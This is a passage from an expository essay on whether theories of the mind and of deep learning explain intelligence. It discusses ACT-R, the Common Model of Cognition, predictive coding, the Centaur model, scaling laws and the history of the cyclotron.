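Neuroscientists have also worked out some circuits. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded a patch of activity in the fly's brain that moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns, like the needle of a compass. Theorists had proposed such a ring in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of the direction they are facing, and later wiring maps of the fly's brain showed connections of the kind the theory requires. This success counts against the most pessimistic reading of the chip experiment. But it fits Jonas and Kording's view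 that the right structure is fairly easy to test once someone has thought of it, and that more data won't supply the idea.

### How ACT-R produces an answer

Cognitive architectures are computer models that start from an idea about the fixed machinery a mind might use for every task. One of the most developed is ACT-R, which Anderson and Lebiere graded on the Newell Test. It has modules for seeing, acting, remembering facts and keeping track of goals. Each module puts its current contents in a small store called a buffer. A central system compares the buffers with a set of if-then rules and applies one rule at a time, each taking about 50 milliseconds.

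Suppose someone sees "3 + 4" and has to say the answer. The visual module puts the numbers in its buffer. A rule then applies: if the goal is to add two numbers, retrieve their sum from memory. Memory returns 3 + 4 = 7, and a second rule makes the speech module produce "seven". If seeing the problem took 85 milliseconds, memory 300, speech 200 and the two rules 100 in total, the whole response would take 685. When several rules apply, the model usually applies the one that has worked best in the past. It can also make mistakes, for example by retrieving 3 + 5 = 8 instead.

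The time a person takes to retrieve a fact from memory depends on how often and how recently they have used it. In the usual version, each use contributes one divided by the square root of the seconds since it happened, and the retrieval time is inversely proportional to the total, if we ignore random noise and help from the context. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has a total of 0.1. If the person also used it 25 seconds ago, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so retrieval takes a third as long. The same formula covers both forgetting and the benefit of practice, as we would want an explanatory theory to do. But the modeller still usually has to write the rules for each new task.

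### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what their three architectures had in common. They called the result a "standard model of the mind", borrowing the name from physics. Researchers now usually call it the Common Model of Cognition.

*Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* matches the model's five components to regions of the brain. It matches long-term memory for facts to the hippocampus and surrounding tissue, working memory to the prefrontal cortex, and memory for procedures to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Perception and action correspond to the sensory and motor areas. The model also specifies how the components communicate, with working memory at the center.

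The comparison with physics makes the Common Model sound more predictive than it is. Once physicists have measured the constants in their Standard Model, they can use it to predict the results of new experiments very precisely, but nobody can predict a person's score on a new task from the Common Model alone. It is mainly a description of the mind's parts and how they fit together, with an estimate of about 50 milliseconds for each cycle.

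Still, the plan can be tested against brain scans. In 2021 Andrea Stocco and colleagues used scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task, and translated the model's connections into a pattern of influences between brain regions. They compared this with six rival plans from neuroscience. Three were hierarchies, in which signals pass up and down a chain of regions, and three had a single region as a hub. The Common Model fitted the scans much better than any rival on every task. *The Structured Mind at Rest* reports that it also fitted best when people lay in the scanner with nothing to do, although the connection strengths changed.

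These results are stronger evidence than most theories of the mind have, because a rival plan could have done better. But the best of the seven plans may still be wrong. The scans average activity over large regions, as one of the methods used on the 6502 did, and inferring influences between such regions led to some false conclusions about that chip. The result at rest is also ambiguous. It could mean that one architecture underlies all thought, as the model's supporters hope, or that the method detects permanent anatomical links that would be there whatever kind of thinking people did.

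### Does the brain predict its input?

Predictive processing is a proposal about what the brain does. Its best-known version, predictive coding, is related to Friston's free-energy principle but, unlike the principle, can be tested. In predictive coding, higher areas of the brain predict the signals from lower areas, and the lower areas send up only the prediction errors.

In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues let mice run on a ball in front of a screen, where scenery moved past at the speed they ran. Sometimes the scenery stopped while the mouse kept running. Some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly when it stopped, as they should if they signal the difference between expected and actual movement.

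But the halt was also a sudden visual event. In 2021 Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem found similar responses when the movement on the screen was unrelated to the mouse's running, and argued that the neurons' ordinary visual preferences could explain them. A 2017 experiment by Alexander Attinger and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They raised mice in the dark except for sessions in front of a screen. One group controlled the scenery by running, while the other watched a replay of what the first group saw. Although both groups saw the same scenery, the mice that had controlled it developed stronger responses to halts.

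Jacob Westerberg and colleagues (2024) tested the theory without any running. They showed mice and monkeys the same picture three times followed by a different one, and repeated this sequence until the change at the end became predictable. Then they occasionally showed the first picture a fourth time instead. Neurons that had merely adapted to the repeated picture would not respond more strongly to this fourth showing, but if the visual cortex signals prediction errors, it should have responded more strongly because the repeat was unexpected.

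Most visual areas did not respond, and the others responded weakly. Responses were more robust in the prefrontal cortex. By contrast, when a different picture interrupted a run of identical ones, neurons in the visual areas responded strongly, as they would if repetition had merely weakened their response to the earlier picture.

The animals may have had no reason to care about the sequence, but the responses in the prefrontal cortex suggest that at least part of the brain had learned it. The experiments make it likely that the visual cortex compares what an animal sees with what its own movements should produce. They count against the broader claim that every level of the brain passes on errors about whatever it has learned to expect.

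### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, proposed no mechanism of this kind. To predict human behaviour across many tasks, they trained Meta's language model Llama further on the results of psychology experiments, and called the new model Centaur. They rewrote 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Most of the experiments involved learning or decisions, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

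Researchers tested Centaur by giving it a transcript of what a person had seen and done so far and asking for the probability of each possible next choice. For people whose data it had not been trained on, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice they actually made. The figure was 57 per cent for psychologists' specialised models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

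Centaur also did well on some new tasks. Its training included a game in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, and it predicted people's choices better than the specialised model when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. It also outperformed the specialised model on a slot-machine task with three options instead of the usual two. On logic problems, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training, it did better than plain Llama but assigned people's actual answers a typical probability of only 19 per cent.

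The comparison with the specialised models was somewhat unfair. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person, but here each model used the same parameter values for everyone. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Centaur could adjust its predictions to each person's earlier choices.

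Namazova and colleagues raised a more serious objection, that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand machine 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying out, and then chooses the right-hand one 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. But if the same model plays by itself, starting with the left-hand machine, it will never switch.

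Centaur also played by itself in a game with two slot machines, where the better machine became the worse one halfway through. It adapted less than a standard learning model did, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. Llama without Centaur's fine-tuning adapted better, though it was worse at predicting people's individual choices. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

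In their own simulations, Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur earned about as much as people in one slot-machine task and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how choices changed during a game, and found that Centaur didn't reproduce the patterns the task was designed to reveal. Both results could be correct, since different choices during a game can produce similar totals. If so, Centaur isn't yet a safe substitute for human volunteers.

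*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur with its instructions removed or replaced. On four tasks, it still beat the specialised models without an explanation of the task, and even with a false instruction to always answer J. Given only the earlier choices, it still won on two of the four. Its predictions got worse in every case, so it makes some use of the missing text. But a person told to always answer J would have done so, and Centaur's success evidently depends partly on statistical patterns in people's choices.

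### Whether prediction explains anything

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, not as the theory itself. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. It also argues that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human thinking and behaves wildly implausibly when given absurd instructions. Critics raised similar objections to Science (2025), noting that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed.

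*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) has the best version of this argument, which is that a theory of the mind has to rule things out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or memories of events to become easier to recall as time passes. The method that produced Centaur would probably fit data from imaginary people whose memory worked in both these ways. Two of the co-authors, Lebiere and Stocco, have a rival approach to defend, but the argument holds regardless. Binz and colleagues showed that Centaur predicts human choices in economic games much better than an artificial player's, which makes it a model of people in particular. However, this comes from its training data rather than any principle about minds.

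Claims that Centaur has become more like a brain don't settle the matter either. Binz and colleagues found that its internal activity predicted brain scans better than plain Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary language models, given information about one of the tasks, came close to Centaur's predictions of behaviour and could also produce a strong match with brain scans. Its methods differed enough from those of Binz and colleagues that the comparison is only rough. Its argument about response times is more convincing. Binz and colleagues found that people were slower when Centaur was less certain of their choice, and counted this as a further success. But people are generally slower when a choice is hard, so any model that predicts choices well should show the same pattern.

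The critics shouldn't dismiss prediction, though, because many explanations in psychology predict very little. Popov (2023) argues that a theory of memory should convince us only when it precisely predicts what individual people will do in any new memory task. He would let researchers first measure each person with a separate set of standard tests, but make no further adjustments. Centaur comes closer to this standard than most theories because it covers a wider range of tasks, but it doesn't provide a small set of principles from which its predictions follow.

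Centaur may help people find such principles. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. An AI system suggested that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule predicted choices better than the original study's explanations but much worse than Centaur did. In the choices that only Centaur got right, people preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had liked it. Binz and colleagues changed the rule so that people weigh both considerations together. The new version predicted choices as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to understand.

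*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tries to automate this kind of work. AI agents developed theories of how people choose between two options by running experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The theories were then tested on data from ten experiments on real people. The study concludes that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. These theories cover only one kind of choice, and nobody has yet derived a principle from Centaur that covers slot machines, memory and logic together.

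## Experiments on artificial neural networks

Artificial networks are much easier to measure than brains. Researchers decide how to build and train a network, and they can record the strength of every connection at every step. They can also train it again with one thing changed, which is impossible with a child. If theorists can explain any kind of learning, they should be able to explain this kind first. But Jonas and Kording also had complete data about the 6502 chip, and the neuroscience methods they tried did not explain how it processes information.

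In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case that a scientific theory of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is on its way. They admit that people still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They see complexity as the obstacle, since nothing about the process is hidden. Billions of numbers affect one another during training, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

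They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", because it would describe how a network moves through its possible settings much as mechanics describes how objects move through space. They set seven aims for it. It should start from first principles, make quantitative statements, and make predictions that experiments can test. It should explain the training process, the network's internal representations and its final connections together. It should be simple enough to give insight, be useful to engineers, and have clearly stated limits. The last aim distinguishes it from the notebook of tides, whose owner can't tell which beaches it applies to.

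### Five kinds of evidence

Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of research that already achieve some of this. One is the study of networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as deep linear networks, which are ordinary networks without the nonlinear step in each unit. The smallest example has two connections in a row, so it multiplies its input by one number and then by another. A single connection could compute the same result, but adding the second connection changes how the network learns.

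Suppose the correct overall multiplier is s, the two connections start out equal, and their product u starts at 0.01. If gradient descent takes very small steps, u grows at a rate of 2u(s − u). It grows slowly at first because u is small, then quickly, and then levels off near s. It gets halfway at time

t = ln(s/0.01 − 1) / 2s

which is about 0.75 if s is 4 and 2.3 if s is 1. With only one connection, it would get halfway at about 0.7 in both cases. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting values, a large deep linear network behaves like many independent copies of this equation, one for each pattern in the data. It therefore learns the strongest patterns first, each in a fairly sudden step. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, so the result seems to capture something real. But a deep linear network can compute only linear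 functions, which aren't enough to tell a cat from a dog.

A second approach is to imagine that each layer has infinitely many units, much as physicists derive the gas laws for infinitely many particles. Theorists using it found two kinds of training, which they call lazy and rich. Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a large number, its connection strengths hardly changed even though the error fell. When they used a small number, the strengths changed a lot and the units lined up with the three they were imitating. Theorists can calculate the errors of lazy networks on new data quite accurately, but lazy networks don't develop new internal features, so they often need more data than the networks used in practice.

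Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues say this belief would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could get in any other way.

The third kind of evidence consists of simple empirical laws. One of them, which concerns the stability of gradient descent, is better understood theoretically than scaling laws are. In a curved valley, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and h is the sharpness of the curve. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With a sharpness of 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and each step ends up further away. The boundary between the two cases is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 at this learning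 rate.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks using all the data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there while the networks kept improving. Later work explained that training doesn't diverge because the valleys in the loss are not perfect parabolas, and overshooting pushes the network towards flatter ground. Theorists can now closely predict the path of training in this setting, but they can't fully explain why the sharpness rises.

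The fourth kind concerns hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. Developers can try many settings on a small network but not on a huge one, and the best learning rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one. Each unit adds up signals from the whole layer below. If training nudges all the incoming connections in a helpful direction, the nudges add up, so a layer 32 times as wide changes its output about 32 times as much. For a common training method, developers can correct this by making the learning rate of the inner layers inversely proportional to their width. A team that found 0.01 best for 256 units would use about 0.0003 for 8,192.

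The full rule, called maximal update parameterization or µP, also covers the starting values and the output layer. Greg Yang and colleagues derived it by working out which settings let an infinitely wide network keep learning new features without its signals growing without limit. In 2022 they trained language models of several widths. Under the usual settings the best learning rate fell as the width increased, but under µP it hardly changed. The theory doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at the widths people use.

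The last kind of evidence is that different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with quite different designs, trained separately on the same pictures, produce nearly identical images when they start from the same random noise. Something other than design details must explain this, and the obvious candidate is the data. There is also evidence that networks trained on images and networks trained on text represent things in increasingly similar ways as they improve, though the measured similarity depends on the method of comparison.

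### A scaling law with numbers

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted the formula

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because nobody can predict every next word. They estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, a as 0.34 and b as 0.28.

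"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" gives a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its number of parameters and the number of tokens it was trained on. The paper's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. A model with this loss is roughly as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing between seven equally likely ones.

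DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its training took slightly less computing power than Chinchilla's, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99, which is higher than Chinchilla's. The smaller Chinchilla did perform better when DeepMind built it. Developers changed their plans after this result, because they had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used.

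In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

| Predicted loss for 70 billion parameters | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Part that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Part due to the network's limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
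| Part due to limited text | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total with 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total with 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |

The two versions give nearly the same prediction for Chinchilla itself, but the refit predicts only about half as much benefit from ten times the text. Two curves can fit the same measurements almost equally well and still diverge beyond the measured range, where developers most want predictions.

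No single set of constants has replaced these. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, say the formula often fits much worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. They prefer to fit size and data separately, or to train a small neural network to predict the loss. These methods may predict the loss more accurately, but they do less to explain it. Constants also don't transfer reliably. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents can depend on data preparation and on whether the network is learning new features.

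Scaling laws are still empirical. Developers can use them to estimate a model's loss before paying to train it, but nobody has derived the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 from a theory.

### Where the exponents might come from

The amount of text needed to reduce the loss depends heavily on the exponent. Halving the part of the loss due to limited text takes about 12 times as much text if the exponent is 0.28, but 8 times as much if it is one-third. A theory that predicted the exponent would explain much of what developers now measure.

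Most explanations start from the fact that some things are much more common than others. Suppose a language model has to learn many separate skills, and the importance of the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k². If the model learns the most important skills first, then after it has learned n of them, the total importance of the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n. The model could learn each skill suddenly, as in the deep linear network, while its total loss fell smoothly.

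Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, give a more exact account, in which more text lets a model use words further back. Words far apart are only weakly correlated, so it takes a lot of text to distinguish their correlation from chance. If the correlation falls with distance n as n^(−β), and the random error in measuring it falls as one over the square root of the number of tokens, then the distance over which the model can use earlier words grows as the number of tokens to the power 1/(2β). They also measured the uncertainty that remains about the next word given n words of context, and found that it falls as n^(−γ). Together, these results imply that the loss falls as the number of tokens to the power −γ/(2β).

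For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.185. A model trained on ten times as much text should be able to use 3.7 times as much preceding context, and the reducible part of its loss should fall by about 35 per cent. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the networks' measured losses over most of the range tested, and neither used a constant fitted to those losses.

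This is close to what an explanatory theory should do, since it connects facts about text to the results of training. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained networks, although networks of different designs gave consistent values. They also tested the theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, while today's largest models can take in more than 100,000.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a different main cause. They argue that the exponent for data is about one-third whatever the text, because of the mathematical function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. On their account, this function shrinks the corrections as the right answer becomes nearly certain, so the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The text affects only the constant multipliers, such as B. They point out that 0.28 and the refitted 0.37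 are both close to one-third.

The exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 are not close to it. This may not be a contradiction, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied networks trained on limited text, while Liu and Gore consider training that uses new text at every step. The fitting method can also matter. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove can make the fitted exponent less than half its proper value. Someone could test the two theories by training the same networks on texts with very different statistics, using new text at every step, and checking whether the exponent changes.

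Barkeshli and colleagues ran a similar experiment on artificial data. They made a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, generated sequences by following links at random, and trained small language models to predict the next point. The sequences contain no power laws, but the loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for dataset size. So scaling laws don't require power laws in the data, and the exponent is not one-third for every kind of data. Liu and Gore could reply that their argument covers only data in which the next item is usually easy to guess, whereas these sequences typically have about a dozen equally likely next points.

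Theorists can derive scaling laws exactly only for much simpler models. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives them for a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on real text. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that none of the rigorous analyses it covers deals with transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

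### Random labels

Predicting the loss on average doesn't answer the older question of why networks do well at all on data they haven't seen. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that existing theory explained this poorly. They took a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, such as birds and trucks, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Although the labels now had no relation to the pictures, ordinary image networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training picture. On new pictures they did no better than chance, which is 10 per cent. With the correct labels, the same kind of network also fitted the training pictures perfectly but got more than 85 per cent of new ones right.

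Classical theory held that a learner succeeds on new data because its flexibility is limited. If it could fit only a few of the possible labellings, it would be unlikely to fit the real one unless it had found a real pattern. But these networks could fit any labelling, including a random one. A guarantee based only on the network's flexibility would have to cover both real and random labels, and with random labels the gap between training and test scores was 90 percentage points, so the guarantee would be correct but too weak to be useful. Zhang and colleagues also found that the standard methods for discouraging memorisation did not account for the networks' success on new data.

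The experiment shows that any explanation of generalisation has to include the data, as the no-free-lunch theorems also imply, and whatever leads training to one of the many solutions that fit. Theorists have since made progress on how gradient descent favours simple solutions, but Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says that existing theory often doesn't specify in advance when a network will generalise. There isn't even a reliable general test of whether a new example is too different from the training data.

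### From loss to task scores

A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can translate a contract or find a bug. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have nothing to do with either task. Two models with the same loss can therefore have different abilities.

Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data in 2025 and found that task scores followed a predictable trend only 39 per cent of the time. Small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. But Akshita Bhagia and colleagues had more success the same year by first predicting a model's loss on the correct answers, then using this to predict its score. They predicted large models' scores on four multiple-choice tests to within two percentage points, using small models that took only 1 per cent as much computing power.

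These results are compatible. Developers can predict a large model's performance from small models when the task is familiar, the small models already do better than chance, and the large model is similar to them in design and data. They can use this method to plan the next model in a series, but not to predict how a model will do on a task that no smaller model can do.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found one reason for the difficulty. On a multiple-choice test, a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the particular wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one. As a model grows, it may give the right answer more probability than before but give one wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. Its loss on the right answer then improves while its score gets worse.

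Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these leaps came mostly from the way people scored the tests. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, it will score about 3 per cent. At 70 per cent per digit it will score about 17 per cent, at 90 about 59, and at 98 about 90. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden rise in the score. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent leaps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

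That explains many of the leaps but perhaps not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The solvable networks also show that sudden learning is possible in principle, since they learn each pattern abruptly.

Whether a change could have been predicted matters more than whether it was sudden. Someone who measured accuracy per digit could have predicted the jump in the five-digit score. If people don't know which smaller steps make up a task, they can't extrapolate from them, even if performance on each step improves smoothly. This is also where the lack of a theory matters most for safety, because scores on dangerous tasks can jump in the same way.

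### Poggio's two principles

Poggio and Gabrieli begin with the tasks rather than the network. Under their principle of sparse compositionality, the functions worth learning consist of small parts, each with only a few inputs. Suppose a result depends on eight quantities with ten possible values each. A complete table would have 100 million entries. But if the quantities combine in pairs, and those results combine in pairs until one remains, seven tables of 100 entries are enough. A deep network whose layers match this structure could learn 700 numbers instead of 100 million.

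They argue that this structure follows from efficient computability, because any computer that gets an answer in a reasonable time does so in small steps. This makes the principle very general, but its generality also limits what it can explain. Good encryption is efficient to compute too, yet it is designed so that nobody can learn it from examples. So something else must explain most of the difference between learnable tasks and hopeless ones.

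This is the purpose of their second principle, genericity, which is that real tasks give a learner useful hints from the beginning. Deciding whether a list of 30 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones is a task without such hints. A computer can solve it in 29 small steps, but on random lists, knowing any 29 of the digits gives no information about the answer, so gradient descent has no simple pattern to start from. In most real tasks, part of the input does give some information about the answer. For example, a single patch of fur makes it slightly more likely that a picture shows an animal.

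Poggio and Gabrieli call genericity the more conjectural of the two principles. It would be stronger if someone measured how many such hints a task offers and used that to predict how much data a network would need. As stated, the two principles explain why learning is possible but don't make quantitative predictions for any particular network.

### Ganguli's programme

Ganguli, a co-author of the theory that derives exponents from text, wants a single science of brains and machines, based partly on the physics of systems with many interacting parts. For example, people used to worry that gradient descent would get stuck in a shallow dip far above the best solution. In a dip, every direction leads upwards. If each direction independently had an even chance of going up or down, 20 directions would all go up about once in a million times, and a network can have billions of directions. Nearly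 every flat place would therefore still have a way down, except near the bottom. That assumption isn't strictly true, but the argument helps explain why such a simple method works.

He also wants to learn from biology how to make AI need less data and energy, and to build computers from new physical devices, including quantum ones. These aims are more about engineering than explanation. Another aim is to build "digital twins", networks that imitate a particular part of the brain closely enough to experiment on. A digital twin of the retina reproduced two decades of experimental results. Researchers have also used a model of an epileptic brain to find signals that controlled the strength of its seizures, and the same signals then worked in the real brain. Like Centaur, a digital twin predicts well but still needs explaining. However, researchers can test its inner workings against recordings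 from real neurons.

Ganguli adopts the physicist Richard Feynman's view that we understand a system when we can say something about what its equations imply without solving them. For example, physicists can say roughly how water will flow round a rock without simulating it. For neural networks, Ganguli wants a series of approximations, from crude and simple to detailed and accurate. By Feynman's standard, people understand some features of training, such as how a network's width affects the learning rate, but not how a large language model writes a proof.

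### Doubts about learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues answer several objections. One is that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They reply that successful deep learning is recent, that many more people are now working on it, and that major sciences took decades too. They concede that explaining large language models will be hard, but expect theories of smaller pieces to be useful first. They agree with some critics that we need a theory of data, but say we also need a theory of how networks learn from it. They doubt that AI will suddenly work out the theory alone, and want people to understand it in any case, because people will have to oversee AI systems.

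*Quick Paper Review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. It says that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts people already knew, and that engineers who work on language models report little practical benefit. It grants that µP is an exception but adds that people can derive the rule from toy models or find it by experiment.

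The complaint about usefulness seems fair, and Simon and colleagues partly concede it. But a toy model that gives the right rule is still a piece of theory. Cagnetta and colleagues also did more than explain a known fact, because their predictions came from measurements of the text and could have been wrong. Nguyen's criticism is more serious, because Newton's theory of gravity works far from the conditions in which he developed it, but few theories of deep learning work far from theirs.

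One commenter on the review concludes instead that sophisticated theories of training have explained so little about the best models because the important complexity is in the data. The reviewer replies by asking why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists there either. Nobody can rule out that there is none, but similar networks reach similar results on the same data, which would be a strange coincidence if there were nothing simple to find.

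### Would this be a theory of intelligence?

Learning mechanics could succeed completely and still not explain much of what people mean by intelligence. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics, the study of particular mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to psychology. Physics applies to every animal, but people don't use it to predict which one will solve a puzzle. According to the review, learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the methods that a particular network has learned.

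It would also cover only some machines. Work on scaling laws mostly concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further with human feedback and rewards, and may let it use tools or reason at length, all of which affect its scores. Brains don't appear to learn by the same procedure as networks, so a theory of gradient descent might explain little about brains.

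Nguyen doubts that intelligence is the right kind of concept for a theory. Mass and charge have fixed roles in physics, whereas people keep revising what they mean by intelligence as machines improve. This is a problem for anyone who wants a formula for intelligence, but a theory could avoid the word and still predict how fast and how well a system will learn a task.

To do that for an unfamiliar system, a theory would need an account of the regularities that make tasks learnable. This account is the part most likely to apply to brains as well, since a child and a language model both depend on such regularities. The work of Cagnetta and colleagues is a small example, since the connections between distant words are properties of the text and don't depend on the reader. If theorists could describe the structure of harder tasks in the same way, they could ask how much of it a child and a network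 each learn from 100 million words.

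## Accelerators, steam engines and aircraft: what was built before its theory

AI companies are not waiting for theorists to finish that work. Whether this is reckless or normal depends partly on how people built earlier machines. The history of particle accelerators seems to support both answers.

Accelerators have been read as evidence both for and against needing a theory of intelligence before building AGI. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) steers protons round a 27-kilometre ring with thousands of magnets, and nobody could have built it by trial and error. On this reading, nobody should expect to build AGI without a theory either. But the first accelerators came decades before the Standard Model and supplied many of the facts it explains, so a theory of intelligence may come out of attempts to build AGI. Kelly takes this more hopeful view, calling AI a new cyclotron, after an early type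 of accelerator. He expects people to use it to take thinking apart and to run experiments on partial minds that they could never run on themselves.

### Lawrence's cyclotron

In 1929 the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence came across an experiment by Rolf Widerøe in a journal. Widerøe had sent ions (electrically charged atoms) through two tubes in a row. He timed an alternating voltage to push each ion twice, which gave it twice the energy of a single push. Adding more tubes would have given the ions more energy but made the machine very long. Lawrence wondered whether a magnet could bend the ions' path into a circle, so that they crossed the same gap repeatedly.

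A magnetic field of strength B pushes an ion with charge q and speed v sideways with a force qvB. Holding an ion of mass m on a circle of radius r takes a force of mv²/r. If we set the two equal, we get v = qBr/m, so an ion that moves twice as fast goes round a circle twice as large and takes the same time. The number of turns per second is

f = qB/2πm

which depends on neither the speed nor the radius. A voltage alternating at this frequency will therefore push the ion at every crossing as it spirals outwards. For a proton in a field of 1 tesla, the frequency is about 15 million turns per second. Physicists had known the laws behind this formula since the nineteenth century.

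Lawrence's student Niels Edlefsen built a first version in 1930 and found a broad peak in the current, which he and Lawrence took for success. In *History of the Cyclotron* (1959), Livingston, the next student on the project, recalls working out that the peak probably came from leftover nitrogen and oxygen ions that had received only one push. His own chamber fitted between magnet poles four inches across, and he used hydrogen molecules that had each lost an electron. At 0.52 tesla, the formula gives 4.0 million turns per second for these ions, and he found a sharp peak there. When he changed the frequency, the peak moved to the field given by the formula. Without the formula, it would have been much harder to tell that his cyclotron worked and Edlefsen's didn't, since both produced a current.

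About 80 pushes of 160 volts each accelerated the ions to 13,000 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt). On 2 January 1931, Livingston reached 80,000 electronvolts with a stronger magnet. A grant of about $1,000 then paid for a machine that accelerated protons to more than a million electronvolts.

The formula left a lot out, including how to stop the beam from spreading as it spiralled. In the next machine, Livingston's group put the detector close to the centre, adjusted the magnet with thin pieces of iron until the beam was strong, and then moved the detector further out, bringing it back whenever they lost the beam. This taught them "the hard way" that the field has to weaken slightly towards the edge. In *History of the Cyclotron*, McMillan (1959), who joined Lawrence's laboratory in 1934, calls the early cyclotron "an experimental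 art" whose practitioners didn't stop to think much about how and why it worked. So even the machine's design was partly trial and error, within limits that the physicists could calculate.

### Splitting nuclei without knowing what they were

Physicists wanted these machines so they could break up atomic nuclei. A nucleus repels protons, and under classical physics a proton needed millions of electronvolts to get in. In 1928 George Gamow used the new quantum mechanics to show that a particle can sometimes pass through a barrier it lacks the energy to get over, an effect called tunnelling. According to CERN Courier's *Cockcroft's subatomic legacy*, John Cockcroft of Cambridge was the first to see that 300,000 electronvolts might therefore be enough to get a proton into a boron nucleus, and that less might be enough for lithium.

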